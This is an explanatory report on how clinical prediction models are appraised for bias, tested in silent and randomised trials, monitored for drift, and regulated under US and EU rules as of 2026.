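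The second review, *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2021), applied PROBAST to the 152 models and to 19 external validations. It rated 148 of the 171 analyses (87%) at high risk of bias. Among the developed models, 56% had too few events, 41% handled missing data badly and 39% did not deal properly with overfitting. The review defined too few events as fewer than 10 per candidate parameter, so the 56% figure has the weaknesses of that rule.

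Of the 152 models, 133 were rated at high risk of bias overall, and 128 of those were rated high risk in the analysis domain. The other five were rated high risk only because of the other three domains.

Newer evidence shows little improvement. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) covers 53 studies. Those using machine learning met an average of 28% of TRIPOD+AI, while those using conventional statistics met 38% of the original TRIPOD. TRIPOD+AI is longer and covers details, such as code sharing, that the original did not emphasise, so the gap may not mean that machine learning researchers report less. Many of the studies probably also predate TRIPOD+AI.

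*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline*, published by de Kanter, Kaul and colleagues in December 2025, provides a tool that divides the checklist into 136 elements, with fixed rules for scoring them. This should make future comparisons easier.

### What a completed checklist proves

A team can complete the TRIPOD+AI checklist without using good methods. The hypothetical hospital team could have fully described its copied records, random split and dropped admissions. It might also have met the wording on performance without checking calibration, because the checklist requires researchers to specify the measures they used but lists calibration only as an example. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality and does not prescribe how to build or test a model.

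The checklist is useful because reviewers can find errors only in what researchers disclose. Anyone who read that the team had copied records before splitting them would distrust the AUROC of 0.92. Poor reporting also wastes sound work, because reviewers cannot pool results that lack the necessary figures, as happened with most of the intensive care studies.

Incomplete reporting also makes appraisal less useful. Andaur Navarro and colleagues (2021) could not tell how 46% of the models they reviewed had handled missing data. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) omitted a full PROBAST+AI assessment because it would mostly have measured what the older studies failed to report, not errors they had made.

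### Do reviewers agree on the ratings?

Reviewers who use PROBAST without training often disagree. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023) asked six people who had never used the tool to rate 42 studies independently. The raters had only the published guidance for the first 20. They then discussed every question, settled their disagreements and wrote a manual for melanoma studies before rating the other 22.

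Kaiser and colleagues measured agreement with AC1, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Rating | AC1 before training | AC1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome domain | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Analysis domain | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Overall | 0.07 | 0.48 |

Agreement remained low for analysis, the domain that most often determines the overall rating. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, because the raters had assessed 20 studies before the second round. Kaiser and colleagues add that members of a group can learn to agree with each other even if another trained group would rate the same studies differently.

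Agreement between reviewers varies in other studies. Two reviewers of cardiovascular models reached a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.33. *Risk prediction models for cognitive impairment*, a review of 19 studies of patients with disease of the small blood vessels in the brain, reports a kappa of 0.78. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* compared ratings across 139 systematic reviews and found low agreement overall.

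Review teams also apply different rules for rating a domain. Moons and colleagues advise that one "no" answer should not automatically make a domain high risk, because reviewers should judge how much the problem matters. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis* (2026) used PROBAST+AI but rated a domain as high risk after any "no" or "probably no". A study with one minor flaw could be rated low risk under the first approach and high risk under the second.

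In *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* (2026), reviewers rated the participants domain as high risk in 66% of assessments because the studies were retrospective. Andaur Navarro and colleagues gave that rating to 24% of models. Most studies of electronic records are retrospective, so a reviewer who treats that design alone as high risk would give nearly all of them that rating, whatever the quality of their data.

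### Do high-risk models perform worse in new patients?

The liver failure review rated 1,410 of 1,417 assessments as high risk of bias. That rating can still be correct, since about 90% of those external validations did not assess calibration, but it is little help in choosing between models when nearly every study receives it. The answers to individual risk-of-bias questions are more informative because they identify the specific problem. Leakage can make an AUROC meaningless, whereas a missing calibration curve does not affect the AUROC but leaves the predicted risks unchecked.

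Large comparisons suggest that the overall rating somewhat predicts how much discrimination a model loses in new patients. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, applied a short form of the tool to 556 cardiovascular models and rated about 95% as high risk and 20 models as low risk. In new patients, the median loss of AUROC, measured as a percentage of its margin above 0.5, was 11.7% for high-risk models and 0.9% for low-risk ones. At those medians, an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.72 for a high-risk model and barely change for a low-risk one.

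The results overlapped considerably. A quarter of the results for models at high risk of bias were gains of at least 2.6%, and a quarter of those for models at low risk were losses of at least 6.2%.

Retel Helmrich and colleagues found a larger difference across 245 external validations of 18 brain injury models. For models at high risk of bias, the amount by which the AUC exceeded 0.5 fell by a median of 18%, while for those at low risk it rose by 8%. The difference remained after they allowed for repeated tests of the same model and for differences in study design.

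However, all the low-risk models came from two development studies, and one family of models, IMPACT, accounted for 127 of the 245 validations. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how well IMPACT performs in new patients. Three of the high-risk development studies used general intensive care patients, so their models may have lost accuracy because brain injury patients differ from that population, not because the analysis was flawed.

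Both comparisons measured the change in AUROC. Overfitting often damages calibration more than ranking, so the comparisons may understate how much worse models at high risk of bias perform. Poor methods can also make a model predict badly or inflate its original AUROC, and the comparisons cannot separate these two effects. The AUROC falls at the next hospital in either case, but a model whose original AUROC was inflated may still be as accurate as other models.

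## What testing and approval are expected before and after a model enters clinical use?

A good external validation shows that a model predicts well on stored data from another hospital. Researchers recommend testing the model on live data, then with a small group of clinicians, and then in a controlled trial before clinicians rely on it. They also recommend monitoring it afterward. US and European laws require only parts of this sequence and do not cover some models.

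*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* sets out six stages for a model. The first two are development and external validation, and the table lists the other four.

| Step | What researchers do | Problems it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Run the model on current patients and hide its predictions | Data that arrive late or not at all, slow software, more alerts than staff could handle |
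| Early supervised use | Show predictions to a few clinicians and watch what they do | Predictions that clinicians misread, ignore or trust too much |
| Controlled trial | Compare patients treated with and without the model | No benefit to patients, or harm |
| Monitoring | Track predictions, outcomes and staff responses for as long as the model runs | Loss of accuracy over time, rare harms |

### Silent trials

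Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses images to predict whether an infant has obstructive hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a blockage. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in earlier data to 0.50 on live data, no better than chance. The infants' ages, the mix of left and right kidneys, and the image format had all changed. After the team corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets.

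Models built from health records have a similar problem with timing. Suppose nurses often wait until the second day of the stay to record whether a patient lives alone. The field looks complete to the developers, who see the finished record, but it is blank for many patients when the long-stay model runs on arrival. If the software treats a blank as "no", the model underestimates the risk for patients who live alone but whose answer is recorded later.

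A silent trial also shows how much work a model would create. A seemingly sensible threshold might flag 15 patients a day when the hospital's discharge planners can see only 10.

The sample sizes for external validation apply here too. The long-stay model would need about 1,650 admissions. A hospital with 50 emergency admissions a day would collect these in 33 days, then need another week to learn how long the last patients stayed. The case-finding model is harder to test silently because researchers must examine a sample of the people it flags to learn which of them have the disease, and it is hard to justify withholding a prediction that someone may have a treatable illness.

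Methods for silent trials vary widely. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a scoping review, cites 2026 work by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial in health care. A hospital that reports a "successful silent trial" may therefore have checked calibration in thousands of patients or only confirmed that the software ran without crashing.

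### Early use with clinicians

DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for the first small studies in which clinicians see a model's output. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published it in 2022, with 17 items specific to artificial intelligence and 10 general ones. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* explains that the guideline covers the setting, the users, their workflow, how they interact with the system, and any safety problems. Like TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI sets no standard that a model must pass.

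These studies are usually too small to show whether patients benefit, but they can show, for example, that clinicians accept a computer's output without enough scrutiny (automation bias) or that a risk score appears on a screen nobody opens.

*Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* (Lee, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reviews 44 studies of models in clinical use and gives the best overview of what goes wrong. It describes several problems that do not affect a model's AUROC. Fourteen of the studies mentioned alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding properly because there are too many alerts, and 11 of these used alerts that interrupted clinicians. Passive displays can get too little attention, and one team blamed its display for low use of the model. Other teams reported extra work, and trainees who rotated through the ward without learning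 the system. Clinicians considered one appendicitis tool unnecessary because they could easily memorise the guidelines behind it.

### What controlled trials have found

An accurate model can fail to help because staff ignore it, because they would have acted anyway, or because no effective treatment exists.

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest randomised trials of a record-based model. The model, CONCERN, estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. It relies heavily on how nurses use the record, such as how often they take vital signs or add comments, because nurses watch a patient more closely when they are worried. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two US health systems, covering 60,893 hospital stays, to use the model or continue usual care.

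In units with the model, the risk of death at any given time was about 36% lower (hazard ratio 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.78), and stays were about 11% shorter. Unplanned transfers to intensive care were 25% more common, possibly because staff recognised deterioration earlier. The result partly answers the objection that such data only repeat what clinicians already know, because a nurse's concern may not reach the doctor until a score draws attention to it. However, staff knew which units had the model, and a reduction in deaths this large needs confirmation in other health systems.

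*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboembolism Prophylaxis Among Hospitalized Children and Adolescents* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports another randomised trial, with a very different result. The trial tested a model that predicts blood clots in hospitalised children, over 17,427 stays at one US children's hospital. In the intervention group, specialists reviewed children with a high predicted risk and recommended preventive treatment where they thought it appropriate. The children's doctors followed only about a quarter of the recommendations to start treatment, and clots were about as common in both groups. Neither external validation nor a silent trial could have shown how doctors would respond, because doctors receive no recommendations in either.

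When randomisation is impractical, a health system can introduce a model in stages and use the hospitals still waiting for it as the comparison. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports a staged introduction at 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the alerts and called hospital staff only when necessary. The researchers compared 15,487 hospital stays that triggered an alert with 28,462 that would have triggered one at hospitals without the system. After adjustment, the risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The hospitals did not start in a random order, so other improvements made at the same time could explain some of the difference.

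Comparing patients in the same hospitals by how staff responded to an alert provides even weaker evidence. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied TREWS, a sepsis alert that monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis who had an alert before receiving antibiotics, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower for those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than for the rest. Clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients whose sepsis is easier to recognise and treat, so the alert may not have caused the whole difference.

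CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard reporting guideline for randomised trials, applies to trials of this kind and adds 14 items. Researchers should report the version of the model, how they handled poor or missing input data, how the model's output contributed to decisions, and what errors it made. Without the version number, a hospital cannot tell whether the model on sale is the one in the trial. A companion guideline, SPIRIT-AI, covers trial protocols.

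### How many patients does a trial need?

A trial usually needs far more patients than a validation study, because a model's effect on patients is small compared with the differences between them. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether using the long-stay model shortens the average stay. Stays average five days with a standard deviation of seven, as in the earlier example, and the hospital hopes to save half a day. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

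n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 7² / 0.5² ≈ 3,070 patients

or about 6,150 in total.

Randomising individual patients may also be impossible, because a discharge planner who learns from the model's predictions for one patient will probably treat the next patient differently. Researchers avoid this by randomising whole wards, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar stays, so each adds less information. With 200 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.01 between them, the required sample size is multiplied by 1 + 199 × 0.01, or 2.99, to about 18,400 patients on 92 wards.

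### How many models reach this stage?

Lee and colleagues searched publications from 2010 to July 2019 and found 44 studies of models that ran inside a record system and were in clinical use. Yang and colleagues found 579 new prognostic models built from records between 2009 and 2019. The two searches used different rules, so the ratio is only a rough guide, and many hospitals use models without publishing about them.

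Of the 44 studies, 32 measured patient outcomes, and 22 of those reported an improvement. That proportion is probably too favourable, because most of the studies were observational and hospitals have less reason to publish failures. Sixteen of the 19 studies of models built or adapted for a particular hospital reported an improvement, compared with six of the 13 studies of models installed unchanged. This fits the case for local validation, but teams that build their own model may also put more effort into making it work.

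Randomised trials of medical AI have become more common, though few concern models like those in this report. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 trials. The largest group, 43%, was in gastroenterology, where many systems help doctors spot growths on video during a colonoscopy. Single-centre trials made up 63% of the total, and 81% of all trials had a positive main result.

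### Monitoring a model in use

Patients, treatments and coding change, so a model that was accurate at launch can become inaccurate, a process called drift. The simplest check is to calculate the ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) every month. The range expected by chance depends on the number of events. A hospital with 1,500 admissions a month expects about 300 long stays, so chance alone should keep the monthly ratio between 0.90 and 1.11 about 95% of the time. With 150 admissions and 30 expected long stays, the range is 0.73 to 1.38, so a small hospital could miss a serious change for most of a year. Even if nothing has changed, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 monthly results will fall outside the 95% range, so staff also need to expect false alarms.

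A successful model is harder to monitor because the care it prompts changes the outcomes used to check its predictions. Suppose 100 patients have a correctly predicted 40% risk of a long stay, and discharge planning prevents 10 of the 40 expected long stays. The observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio is 30/40, or 0.75, so the model seems to overestimate risk. If the hospital recalibrates it, the same patients will have a predicted risk of 30%. If discharge planning is offered only above a 35% threshold, they would then lose it. To avoid this, hospitals need to record who received help because of a prediction, and ideally continue to compare some wards with and without the model.

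Monitoring should therefore cover both the accuracy of the predictions and how staff respond to them. Someone also needs the authority to switch the model off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that many papers called for clear ownership and a plan for retiring models, but it found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire them in practice.

### When the FDA treats a model as a medical device

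In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress excluded some software from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion for decision support. Software has to meet all four of these criteria to escape regulation as a device:

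1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or sensor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or general medical information such as guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

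The case-finding model uses diagnoses and prescriptions, so it should meet the first two criteria, but whether it meets the third is less certain. Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a specific disease did not meet the third criterion. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, both the 2022 version and its January 2026 replacement exclude software that gives a specific diagnostic or treatment output. But the new version adds that the agency intends not to enforce the device rules when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

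Simple models meet the fourth criterion more easily. A doctor can check a regression with eight predictors and published coefficients against the patient's notes, but can hardly do the same for a neural network that uses thousands of codes.

If the model is a medical device, the company usually needs FDA permission to sell it. The most common route for AI is 510(k) clearance, in which the company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring* presents Bayesian Health's announcement of such a clearance in May 2026. Epic's sepsis model was introduced in hundreds of hospitals without 510(k) clearance.

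The FDA sets no general minimum sample size for these models and does not always require testing in new hospitals. Its reviewers judge the evidence for each product, and clearance rarely depends on a randomised trial. In January 2026 the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, as JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes. A company can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, such as retraining on new data, to avoid applying again for each one.

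The FDA designed its system for companies that sell products, so it fits awkwardly with hospitals that build their own models. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the agency, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the idea.

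### The federal disclosure rule and its removal

A different set of federal rules applies to electronic health record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, a developer that supplies a predictive tool as part of certified software has had to give users 31 items of information about the tool, including its purpose, funding, training data, validation process and performance. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

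The rule covered a wide range of tools because its definition of a predictive tool did not depend on risk or intended use, according to DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023). It therefore covered a length-of-stay model from the record vendor, even if the FDA did not regulate that model. The rule set no minimum sample size. It listed external validation among the items to disclose, but developers without results could say that they were unavailable.

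ONC has now abolished these requirements. It proposed doing so in December 2025, along with removing 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The final rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), removes only 14 criteria but still ends the disclosures. The duties it ends include regularly updating the information and managing risks, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026). The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), so developers have to comply with the requirements until then.

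ONC argued in favor of the removal that clinicians rarely opened the information while treating patients, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that most public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the real readers are the committees that choose and oversee a hospital's software.

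That reply is strong because a committee might read the information once, before buying the tool, and use it to decide whether bedside clinicians ever see a prediction. The number of clinicians who open the information during care is a poor measure of its value for that purpose. ONC's argument about the FDA also has a gap because many predictive tools in record software are not medical devices. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their purchase contracts and ask for them again at every update. A large health system may be able to insist on this, but a small rural hospital has less bargaining power.

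The nondiscrimination rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act applies to hospitals rather than developers. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal money have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether tools that support clinical decisions use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The rule does not require hospitals to measure a model's calibration slope.

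### European device law and the AI Act

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation covers software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, including the prediction or prognosis of disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, on a scale from I to III, and the class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or above before they are sold.

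The manufacturer must produce a clinical evaluation showing that the software achieves its intended benefit, and then keep collecting data on its performance. The regulation requires enough clinical evidence for the product's purpose and risks, but it sets no minimum number of patients and does not list external validation as a separate requirement. A notified body could still reasonably object to a model tested only in the hospital that built it. Hospitals that make software for their own use are exempt from most of the rules if no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

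The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in devices that need assessment by a notified body. The case-finding model would probably qualify. Developers will have to use data that are relevant and "sufficiently representative" of the people and setting concerned, state the system's accuracy in its instructions, and monitor it after sale. Hospitals will have to supervise its use and keep its logs. The Act also gives no minimum sample size. A model tested on 40 cases could be well documented while its performance remained too uncertain for use, and a regulator would have to decide whether the testing was adequate.

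These duties do not apply yet because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed regulating AI in medical devices mainly through device law. Until the duties apply, the Medical Device Regulation remains the main check on a diagnostic model in Europe.

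### Why a length-of-stay tool can escape

Most of these rules depend on a model's purpose, and length-of-stay predictions often serve an administrative one. The Cures Act also excludes software for hospital administration, such as admissions, scheduling and business analytics. A model that forecasts next week's demand for beds fits that description. It would not be a medical device in Europe either, because it has no medical purpose. Nor would it normally be high-risk under the AI Act, because the listed health uses are ones such as emergency triage and eligibility for public services.

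| Rule | Minimum sample size? | External validation required? | Length-of-stay model for bed planning | Case-finding model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | No | Not in general | Not covered | Covered unless it meets all four criteria |
| ONC disclosures, until 28 December 2026 | No | No, only disclosure of results if available | Covered if the record vendor supplies it | Covered if the record vendor supplies it |
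| US nondiscrimination rule | No | No | Not covered unless it informs patient care | Covered |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | No | Not by name | Not covered | Covered, usually class IIa or higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties from 2027 and 2028 | No | Not by name | Usually not covered | Covered if a notified body has to assess it |

The same formula can move from one column to the other when its use changes. Suppose a hospital first uses the long-stay model to plan staffing. Later, ward staff see each patient's prediction and use it to decide who gets a discharge planner. Eventually, surgeons begin to postpone operations for patients with a high predicted risk. This last use affects treatment, but the software may look the same as before, and no regulator would learn of the change unless the hospital or the vendor reported it.

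Light regulation of the model's first use, bed planning, is reasonable because a forecasting error wastes money and causes inconvenience before it harms anyone. Problems arise when the model's use gradually changes, which a hospital can catch only if it keeps a list of its models and what staff do with them. The ONC disclosures were the only federal requirement that applied to the bed-planning model regardless of its purpose.

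### Do hospitals test models on their own patients?

No rule requires local validation, so each hospital decides whether to test a model. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals to a 2023 survey by the American Hospital Association. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 79% used models from their electronic health record vendor, 61% had tested their predictive models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

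ONC's brief *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* reports that the share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71% in 2024. Among these hospitals, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% reported evaluating it after introducing it. The two analyses may have counted evaluation differently, so part of the apparent rise in evaluation since 2023 may not be real. Small, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive AI.

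These are hospitals' own answers to a questionnaire, and they do not show how good the tests were. A hospital could truthfully say it had evaluated its model whether it calculated one AUROC from 30 events or checked calibration in several patient groups with thousands of events. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports an industry survey that gives some reason to doubt the quality of testing, with 93% of health systems using some form of AI but fewer than half having a dedicated data environment for testing it.

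In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven elements include a formal governance structure, assessment of risk and bias, continuing checks on quality, and confidential reporting of safety incidents. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they tested a tool and whether the test patients resembled their own, then monitor the tool more closely when it has more influence on care.

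The Joint Commission's guidance is voluntary, and a hospital can keep its accreditation without following it. It doesn't specify a sample size, so a hospital that wants to test the long-stay model locally has to work out how many admissions it needs. From 28 December, federal certification will no longer require record vendors to answer the questions that the Joint Commission wants hospitals to ask.
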